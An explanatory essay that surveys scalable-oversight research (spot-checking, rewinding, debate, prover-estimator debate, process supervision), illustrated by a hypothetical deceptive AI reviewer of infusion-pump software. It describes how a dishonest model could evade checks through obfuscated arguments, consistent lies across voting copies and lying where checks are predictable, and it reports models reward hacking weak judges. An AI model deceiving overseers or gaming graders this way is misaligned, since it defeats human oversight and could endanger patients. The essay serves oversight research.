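With ε = 0.1, the checker asks 20 questions, whether the record has 200 entries or 2 million. Each question has more than a 10 percent chance of finding a false answer, so the chance that all 20 miss is at most about 14 percent. The formal theorem guarantees only that a false conclusion passes no more than half the time, but the checker can lower that rate by repeating the protocol. The guarantee holds only against deceivers who lack the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against unlimited computing power, but these require more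 work from the checker.

They have another protocol that needs only one question and no robustness, but the oracle itself must be a polynomial of fairly low degree. Someone could put a database into that form, but nobody knows how to do so with a nurse's judgment.

The main question is whether real judgments are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that they should be, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

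Asking several nurses each question helps with honest mistakes but does not make the pump argument robust in their sense. Suppose nine nurses answer each of the 200 questions, for 1,800 answers in total. If all 200 majority verdicts have to be favorable, every claim is still essential, so the reviewer can overturn the conclusion by changing five nurses' answers to one question, less than 0.3 percent of the total. To catch that 89 percent of the time, the group would have to recheck about 650 of the 1,800 answers. It would do better to settle 179 of the 200 verdicts itself.

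Spot-checking is better suited to conclusions that rest on many answers taken together. The claim "Most nurses understand the new alarm screen" might rest on 500 separate answers. If 80 percent are favorable, 150 favorable answers would have to change to bring the favorable share down to half. The group could put such claims in the tree and spot-check the answers beneath them, though one wrong claim in the tree could still make the final judgment wrong.

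Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they list as an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Their checker needs a full description of the computation, even if the computation is too long for the checker to carry out. They leave open what to do about tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

### Rewinding the model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which is possible only when the checker controls the machine on which the AI runs. After the model has settled on its record, the checker saves the model's state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it cannot adjust its answers to keep them consistent and has to answer as if it had written everything down beforehand.

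For robust computations, an honest model always convinces the checker, and a dishonest one succeeds at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Repeating the protocol can make that probability as small as needed. The number of questions to the oracle again depends mainly on 1/ε. After the checker reads the description of the computation once, its remaining work depends mostly on the length of the input and output.

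The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. A hospital group that uses its reviewer through a supplier's website cannot rewind the model, so the group would have to run it themselves or trust the supplier to rewind it.

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from six pixels of an image and was right 59.4 percent of the time. The computation collected the oracle's verdicts on many random sets of six pixels and determined whether most of them favored a given digit. The largest version used about 67 million verdicts, but the checker needed a median of only 80. The median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size because the computations stayed about equally robust. Changing the outcome required changing around 31 percent of the verdicts, so 76 random checks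 would all miss a false outcome less than once in a trillion attempts.

The savings in time were smaller. The checker was faster than running the computation directly only above about seven million verdicts, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long. The model giving the proof took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. These timings understate the protocol's advantage, because the researchers had worked out all the classifier's verdicts in advance and looking each one up took almost no time. The number of questions would matter far more if the oracle were a person or a large model.

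The test provides little evidence about real oversight. The researchers chose 50 images on which the vote was already fairly robust, and the reported runs used honest models, so they measured how much checking the protocol requires, not how well it catches lies. The protocol is also unnecessary for a simple majority, which, as Guan and colleagues point out, the checker could estimate by sampling about as many verdicts without the model's help. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but their experiment included no such questions.

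### Where to inspect a long chain

So far, the order of the claims hasn't mattered. In a long process, each step uses the previous step's output, so the group also has to decide where in the sequence to check. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies this problem for factory lines and AI reasoning. A final test shows whether the product works, but not which step caused a failure.

Evidence about an early step fades as later steps blur the difference between good and bad work. If each step preserves at most a share η of the evidence, then k steps preserve at most η^k. With η at 0.85, at most 0.03 percent of the evidence about the start of the process remains for a final test after 50 steps. Up to 1.7 percent remains for an inspection after 25 steps, a limit nearly 60 times as high.

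Emadi calculates how far back someone can trace a fault from final results alone. In an example of a 50-stage process for making computer chips, testing 10,000 finished wafers lets the factory trace a fault back about 47 stages if η is 0.85, so it needs at least one inspection along the way. If η is 0.90, the range is 72 stages, so the final test may be enough.

When every step blurs the evidence equally, inspections should be evenly spaced, because the hardest fault to trace is at the start of the longest uninspected stretch. With three inspections in a chain of 20 steps, that means inspecting after steps 5, 10 and 15. In simulations of that case, even spacing reduced the worst error by 40 to 47 percent compared with placing inspections randomly or bunching them near the beginning or end. When some steps blur the evidence more than others, each inspection should come as late as the evidence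 will last, which puts more inspections where the evidence fades fastest. The number of inspections has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the chain.

These results concern a fault that recurs over many runs, and the hospital group may have only one run and one lie. Also, if the engineers always check claims 50, 100 and 150, a deceptive reviewer can make sure those three are true and lie elsewhere. The engineers can keep most of the benefit of even spacing by dividing the 200 claims into 20 blocks of ten and checking one random claim in each. No long stretch goes unchecked, and a single lie still has a 10 percent chance of being caught wherever it is.

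The even schedule makes more sense for installing the update. An engineer who compares a pump's settings after each stage checks the result of all the work so far, rather than one claim, and may still see a fault that appeared two stages earlier.

### Voting on every step

A model can repeat every step several times so that the answers can be compared, instead of someone choosing which steps to check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier attempts with language models had gone wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

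The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. It completed the puzzle without an error.

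Let p be the probability that one call gives the right answer, and suppose that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the winner must lead by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If each move is accepted only once it leads the alternatives by three votes, the error rate drops to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing all million moves correctly rises to about 99.9 percent.

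The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows slightly faster than the number of steps. For example, with a model that is right 99 percent of the time, a 95 percent chance of a perfect run requires a lead of four votes for a million steps and six for a billion. The steps have to be small because the chance that two calls agree on every move shrinks quickly as each call handles more moves, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

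Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and the mistakes are fairly independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

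Repeated attempts may help less on other tasks. Emadi had a language model continue the same partly finished math problems many times and found a correlation of about 0.49 between the outcomes. At that level, even an unlimited number of attempts provides only about as much information as two independent ones. When one wrong answer is more likely than the right one, requiring a larger lead makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. If the right answer has a 40 percent chance at some step and one wrong answer has the other 60 percent, a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23 percent of the time, and a lead of ten picks it 2 percent of the time.

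Consistent deception is the extreme case. If the pump reviewer is trying to hide the fault in the drug orders, every copy may give the same false answer at that step. The false answer then wins by three votes to none, just as a correct answer would on an easy step. Voting can catch the lie only if enough of the voters are honest, and using copies of one model doesn't ensure that.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps could also make AI safer because a model that sees only one step has less opportunity to plan or cooperate in deception. This is plausible for moving disks or converting units, where the model can't tell from the step what depends on it. But a model asked whether new pump software still enforces the maximum dose of morphine can infer much about the stakes from the question.

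## Finding the false step in an argument too large to read

If the reviewer's case for the pump update had 5,000 steps and one was false, engineers with time for 20 random checks would have a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. They would have a much better chance with help from someone who knew where to look.

Debate is a way to get that help from a second AI. One AI defends a conclusion, a critic attacks it, and a person decides who wins. The hospital group could have the reviewer split its case in half and have the critic say which half contains the error. They then repeat this with the half the critic chose. After at most 13 rounds, only one of the 5,000 steps is left for an engineer to check.

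### Why debate looked promising

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play this game against each other. The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI says that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If it correctly says 95 for the lower half, it has to say 75 for the upper half, where there are 73. The critic picks the upper half, and the AI has to split its count of 75 between the two halves of that range. At least one of the new numbers will be wrong, because they have to add up to a false total. After about ten rounds, the AI is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. If the range contained 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many to count, the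 debate would still take only about 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both sides play as well as possible, a judge limited to fast computations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single AI offering a proof, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers have short, easily checked proofs. The researchers present the result as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms.

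The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To tell which half of the prime count is wrong, the critic has to know how many primes each half contains. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they can no longer expand only the disputed parts.

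### What human debaters found

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the questions in those tests as mostly simple but counterintuitive physics problems, largely from the book *Thinking Physics*.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

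| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Give vague answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Change the meaning of a word later in the debate | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement |
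| Return to the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |

The second rule lets a critic attack the combining step. The third rule suits AI better than people, so the researchers had a teammate answer for the debater. The teammate had seen only the earlier part of the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines how debaters may also steer a judge without lying.

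The new rules did not stop obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the false step. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied.

Honest arguments were often just as hard to judge. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement over any bottom-level claim was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so the debates show that the problem arises in practice but not how often.

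### A false step that neither side can identify

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes so large that no known method could feasibly recover them. The debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 is prime.

A computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't identify the divisors 3 and 5. Tests of this kind work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

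A dishonest debater can still argue that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no divisors. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, so the debater splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a divisor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, it could find the factors of RSA-2048.

The honest debater therefore has to guess. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range again, and after about 1,000 rounds only one candidate is left. The chance that the honest debater guessed right every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the debate almost certainly ends on a number that does not divide RSA-2048. The judge then finds that the dishonest debater's last claim is true.

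The honest debater can object that some step must be wrong, because the test shows that the number isn't prime. That is correct, but the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the proof that the test works. It can say that its own argument is sound, so the proof must contain an error, although it doesn't know where.

A judge who can't follow either argument sees two long arguments whose steps pass whenever someone checks them, each with an opponent who insists that one step is false. If the judge accepts this objection, anyone can use it to defeat any long argument, but if the judge ignores it, obfuscated arguments win. The only remaining difference is that steps in the honest argument always pass, while steps in the dishonest one almost always do. The judge would have to check so many steps to detect this difference that the debate would save no work.

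Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than finding an error in the proof of the test, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence that none exists than failing to find factors is. They worry about cases where the honest and dishonest arguments look more alike.

They also give a recipe that produces obfuscated arguments in pure logic. Let F be the false claim that the pump update is safe. The reviewer chooses a statement A that neither side can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. It then makes two claims:

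- A is true.
- If A is true, F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is false, and logicians count the second as true because its condition isn't met. If A is true, only the second claim is false. Either way, exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which. The reviewer can split each claim again using another unsettled statement. After 12 rounds, there are 4,096 claims, only one of which is false, so each has a 99.98 percent chance of being true.

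A debater can choose claims that are probably true if its answer is right and have about a 50 percent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After enough rounds, it has either reached a true claim it can defend or collected enough false assumptions to support its answer.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in a debate only if checking steps at random would also find the flaw, either because the argument is short or because a false conclusion would require many false steps. They think many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may know the answer from experience, but an argument that a layperson can follow may be too long and unfamiliar for the expert to find an error in it.

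### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a revised version that fixes an error in the original theorem.

The AI that defends the conclusion is the prover. The other AI is the estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate works as follows:

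1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the main claim is true. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, if the estimator thinks its answer is likely.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
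4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the larger claim with the estimator's earlier figure. If the two differ, the prover gains points for having named the direction of the error correctly and loses points for having named it wrongly.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim.
6. Once the claim is small enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses points depending on how far the estimator's last figure was from the person's verdict, and in which direction.

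Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and later rounds are worth more points than earlier ones.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible divisors into ten ranges, claiming that each contains no divisor. The estimator can't identify which of these claims is false, so it estimates that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with its earlier estimate that the number is certainly not prime, so the comparison in step 4 doesn't help the prover.

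The prover then picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. For simplicity, suppose that a person can settle the claim immediately. Nine times in ten, the range has no divisor and the prover gains 0.1 points. One time in ten, it contains the divisor and the prover loses 0.9 points, so its average gain is zero. The prover could do better only if it knew something about where the divisor was, so it gains nothing from an argument whose false step neither it nor its opponent can find.

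Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover, some estimator can do this with limited extra computation. But the extra computation grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, their bound includes a factor of about a billion, so each split must have only a few parts. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator needs the right answers, so it is not practical, and developers would have to rely on training to find the estimator.

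The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it is better suited to training than to a hospital group deciding about one update. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts.

### When small errors add up

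Prover-estimator debate can reject a correct argument. Suppose the prover correctly claims that a number is prime, but a dishonest estimator gives the claim only a 50 percent chance of being true. The prover splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and correctly claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. The estimator gives a 50 percent chance that exactly one range contains a divisor, with each range equally likely. It therefore gives each of the prover's ten claims a 95 percent chance of being true.

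Those figures fit the estimator's false claim of 50 percent. The prover knows they are wrong, but the estimator has spread one large error across the ranges, so whichever range the prover picks, the estimator is off by only 5 percentage points. With 1,000 ranges, the error in each would be only 0.05 points.

The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors in the parts cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. Researchers measure stability with a number called ρ (rho). If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors combine in the worst possible way.

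| How the conclusion depends on its parts | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has up to a 1 percent chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies must favor a drug, and 66 do | About 4 | About 4 percent |
| A majority of 99 studies must favor a drug, and only 50 do | 50 | 50 percent |
| All 60 sub-claims about the pumps must be true | 60 | 60 percent |

In the first row, 17 of the 66 favorable studies, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the other two rows, one error is enough.

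Mathematical proofs, close votes and safety arguments in which every claim is essential are likely to be unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect more stability in science and law, where a conclusion can rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, none of them decisive. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest.

Instability can make a truthful prover lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one, because the estimator can still defeat false arguments. A truthful prover needs to find only one stable argument. Overlapping tests of each dose limit wouldn't provide one for the pumps, because every limit would still have to work, just as asking more nurses each question didn't make the argument robust.

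### A simpler protocol and its limits

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol. The prover splits the claim into parts and says which are true. The critic then calculates ρ from the prover's answers. If ρ is above a limit set in advance, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a part at random, favoring parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part until a person judges the last one.

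If a claim is false, the critic has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false part. In the example of 66 favorable studies, if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of them don't support it, so a random choice finds one at least about a quarter of the time. After d rounds of splitting, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1 in ρᵈ.

Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim splits into 99 parts, and ρ is 4 throughout. The argument then has 970,299 claims at the bottom, and each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. Repeating the debate 142 times raises that chance to at least 89 percent, and each debate needs only one human judgment.

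This improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the earlier estimator had to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The critic needs to know only how the conclusion depends on its parts, not which parts are false.

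They also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments if its only way to learn about those judgments is to ask for them. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to every argument, not just the hardest ones.

For the pumps, therefore, debate isn't guaranteed to save the engineers any work. If the five main sub-claims each rest on 12 smaller ones and every claim is essential, a debate has a 1 in 60 chance of ending on a single false claim, the same as picking one of the 60 at random. The engineers would do better to check 54 of the 60 directly, for a 90 percent chance of finding the false one. A critic that happened to point them to the fault could still save most of that work, but no protocol of this kind can guarantee that saving.

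The protocol also assumes that the person judges the final claim correctly and that an honest prover can answer every part. Everyone has to agree beforehand on a rule for how the parts settle each claim, such as "a majority of the studies decides", and people have to be able to verify that the rule works. For the pumps, the rule would be the combining step, which is one of the claims the group has most reason to doubt.

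### Experiments with human and model judges

Irving and colleagues ran a small test with a classifier that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, like the one Guan and colleagues later used. When two AI systems competed to influence its answer by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Pixels are unusually good evidence because the systems could choose which ones to show but couldn't change them.

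Results with written arguments have been mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which short debates about a reading passage didn't help judges. Debate did help when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently work better than having the judges answer directly.

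In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about science and technology for 507 non-experts. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

| What happened between the two choices | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People read a debate | 41.3 percent | 57.6 percent |
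| People questioned a single adviser | 51.3 percent | 48.8 percent |
| People read a debate and were then tested on a related question | 50.6 percent | 58.4 percent |
| Several people read a debate and took a weighted vote | 45.8 percent | 65.3 percent |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but the gain on related questions isn't. Debate therefore helped people, though they were still wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also started with a lower score than the single-adviser group, so the difference in improvement may overstate the benefit of debate.

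AI judges improved less consistently. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Groups of AI judges did not improve significantly, even with more members. In groups of the same kind of judge, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

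*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with having the stronger model defend its solution without a critic, and measured the judge's accuracy by macro-F1.

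| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

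Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so one independent critique would have taken less computation and been about as useful. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. However, the hospital group could test for both conditions by planting errors in old reports before it relied on a critic.

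Debate may be more useful in training, where a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent before declining. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

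The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

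## Training a model on its steps rather than its results

Most of the checks so far apply to an argument a model has already written. Trainers can also try to get the model to write sounder steps by changing what they reward.

Suppose a model in training gets this problem: "A bag holds 50 milliliters of a drug. A pump delivers 2 milliliters an hour for 2 hours. How much is left?" The model writes two steps:

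1. To find the amount delivered, add the rate to the number of hours: 2 + 2 = 4.
2. Subtract that amount from the bag: 50 − 4 = 46.

The answer is right, but the first step adds when it should multiply. Under outcome supervision, the trainer compares 46 with the answer key and rewards the whole solution, including the addition. Under process supervision, the trainer marks the first step wrong. In the next problem, the pump delivers 3 milliliters an hour for 5 hours, and a model that has learned to add will answer 42 milliliters instead of 35.

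People cannot grade every step a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model to do it. Researchers call this second model a process reward model, or step-grader.

### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of training on steps and training on results for a language task. They trained a large language model on grade-school math problems, then measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among correctly answered problems, the share whose solution contained at least one wrong step. They measured the second for safety reasons, because a wrong step behind a right answer is harder to filter out than a wrong final answer.

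To collect step labels, the researchers showed people a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the model's first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. The researchers discarded about 20 percent of the data, mostly because the labelers disagreed or the problem was ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

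| Training method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | 23.5 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Imitating solutions written by people | 22.3 percent | 11.4 percent |
| Imitation, with a grader trained on final answers | 14.8 percent | 4.4 percent |
| Imitation, with a grader trained on step labels | 14.1 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Imitation, then more training against the final-answer grader | 12.7 percent | 3.4 percent |
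| Imitation, then more training against the step-grader | 12.9 percent | 3.8 percent |

In every row, the model made 96 attempts at each problem. The researchers took the most common answer in the first two rows and used a grader to help choose the final answer in the others.

Imitation counts as process supervision here because the model learns from every step of a person's solution. It barely improved the final answers, but the solutions that reached correct answers had far fewer wrong steps. Surprisingly, the grader trained only on final answers did about as well as the step-grader. Its scores matched people's step labels more closely than the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their problems. The step error rates are also rough. The 3.8 percent in the last row falls to 0.5 percent if a mistake counts only when both raters saw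 it, and rises to 7.1 percent if one rater is enough.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as the earlier study. This time process supervision clearly produced better final answers as well. Their best system solved 78 percent of a representative set of test problems. They also found that each label helped more when they chose carefully which solutions to have labeled.

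In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped the method would be more accurate and safer than outcome supervision, but said it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond math.

### Why training moved back to outcomes

Developers have since trained leading reasoning models largely on outcomes, especially after DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes the usual method and its appeal. A model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. The method doesn't require training a separate model to grade answers, and a program that compares a number with an answer key is hard to fool.

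Step-graders, by contrast, are hard to build. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, explain that labels from people are hard to collect in large numbers, so developers often generate them automatically. A program restarts the model from each step many times and counts the step as good if the model can still reach the right answer. This method takes a lot of computation and can approve a bad step. In the bag problem, a model that restarts after the faulty addition will subtract 4 from 50 and get the right answer, so the program would count the addition as good.

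Models can also learn to exploit a step-grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step-graders bring back this weakness, which developers had avoided by checking final answers with a program. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded a model for its combined score from a step-grader, the score kept rising while the share of right answers stayed flat. The graders they examined were also less reliable on harder problems, giving many correct solutions low scores.

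Outcome rewards have their own weakness, which is that they teach nothing when every attempt gets the same result. If each attempt is right with probability p, a group of G attempts will all score the same with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, there is a 92 percent chance that eight attempts at it will all be wrong. Before training, one small model in Agrawal and colleagues' tests earned no reward on 46 percent of the problems in one collection and 83 percent in a harder one. After one training pass through the problems, it still earned no reward on 40 and 78 percent of them.

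Their solution is to use the step-grader only when every attempt fails. If some attempts succeed and others don't, the reward depends only on the answer check. The step-grader's scores also count only relative to those of other attempts at the same problem, so a stylistic trick that raises every score equally doesn't increase the model's reward, though one that appears in only some attempts still could. Compared with outcome rewards alone, this method improved average accuracy by about 20 percent for the smaller of two models and 12 percent for the larger.

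### Better answers with worse reasoning

Outcome training can also make a model's written reasoning worse while its answers improve. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with chess, where a program can check each claim about a position.

The researchers first taught two language models to write their reasoning in a fixed format. A model had to name candidate chess moves, say what each would capture, predict how play would continue, estimate its chance of winning after each move, and then choose one. The researchers then continued the training in two ways. One rewarded only the quality of the chosen move. The other, which they call verifiable process supervision, also checked the model's intermediate claims against the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

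| Model and training | Found the best move | Average error in claimed chances of winning (0 to 1) | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2 percent | 0.310 | 96.1 percent |
| Qwen3-8B, rewards for moves | 53.4 percent | 0.452 | 72.1 percent |
| Qwen3-8B, rewards for moves and claims | 53.6 percent | 0.218 | 97.8 percent |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5 percent | 0.346 | 97.8 percent |
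| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewards for moves | 54.1 percent | 0.732 | 31.2 percent |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewards for moves and claims | 54.5 percent | 0.286 | 98.5 percent |

Rewarding only the moves more than doubled the share of best moves, but the second model then contradicted its analysis more than two thirds of the time. The first model began listing the same candidate move repeatedly instead of comparing different ones. Rewarding the claims as well prevented this without reducing accuracy.

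The pattern was weaker in math. With a small model on grade-school problems, outcome rewards raised the share of right answers from 45 to 76 percent, but the share of correct calculations within the steps only from 64 to 66 percent. The final answer matched the conclusion of the written reasoning 62 percent of the time, down from 82 percent. When the steps were rewarded too, the model again got 76 percent of answers right, 91 percent of the calculations were correct, and the answer matched the reasoning 89 percent of the time.

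This result is serious for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. A hospital group that reads the reviewer's steps to judge its verdict on the pumps would learn little if the reviewer's verdicts contradicted its steps.

Programmed checks are harder to exploit than a learned grader, but they cover only what someone can program. A program that checked the calculations in the bag problem would pass the faulty step, because 2 + 2 does equal 4 and the mistake was deciding to add. No existing program can check the claim that nurses will notice a new alarm the way Stockfish can check a chess move.

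### Learning to check steps without step labels

Fan and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to grade steps well without any step labels. They gave a model a problem and a finished solution, and had it reason about the solution, mark each step as valid or invalid, and say whether the final answer was right. They rewarded it only for judging the final answer correctly. The idea was that a model has to inspect the steps to judge the answer well, so rewarding correct verdicts would also reward careful inspection.

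They tested the result on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a math solution or confirm that there isn't one.

| Grader | Labels used to train it as a grader | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shep | Automatic step labels from restarts | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People's step labels, from OpenAI's collection | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
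| The same Qwen3-4B model after Fan and colleagues' training | 3,200 labels for final answers | 85.2 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

The graders are built on different models. Even before being trained as a grader, the newer Qwen3 model beat the one trained on people's labels. Its improvement from 60.3 to 85.2 is therefore better evidence for the method than its lead over the older graders.

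Fan and colleagues also worked out when this should succeed. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The model's reasoning must contain at least

A − B − C

bits of information about which steps are right. A is how uncertain the verdict is before the model reasons. B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate on verdicts. C is how uncertain the outcome would remain for someone who already knew which steps were right.

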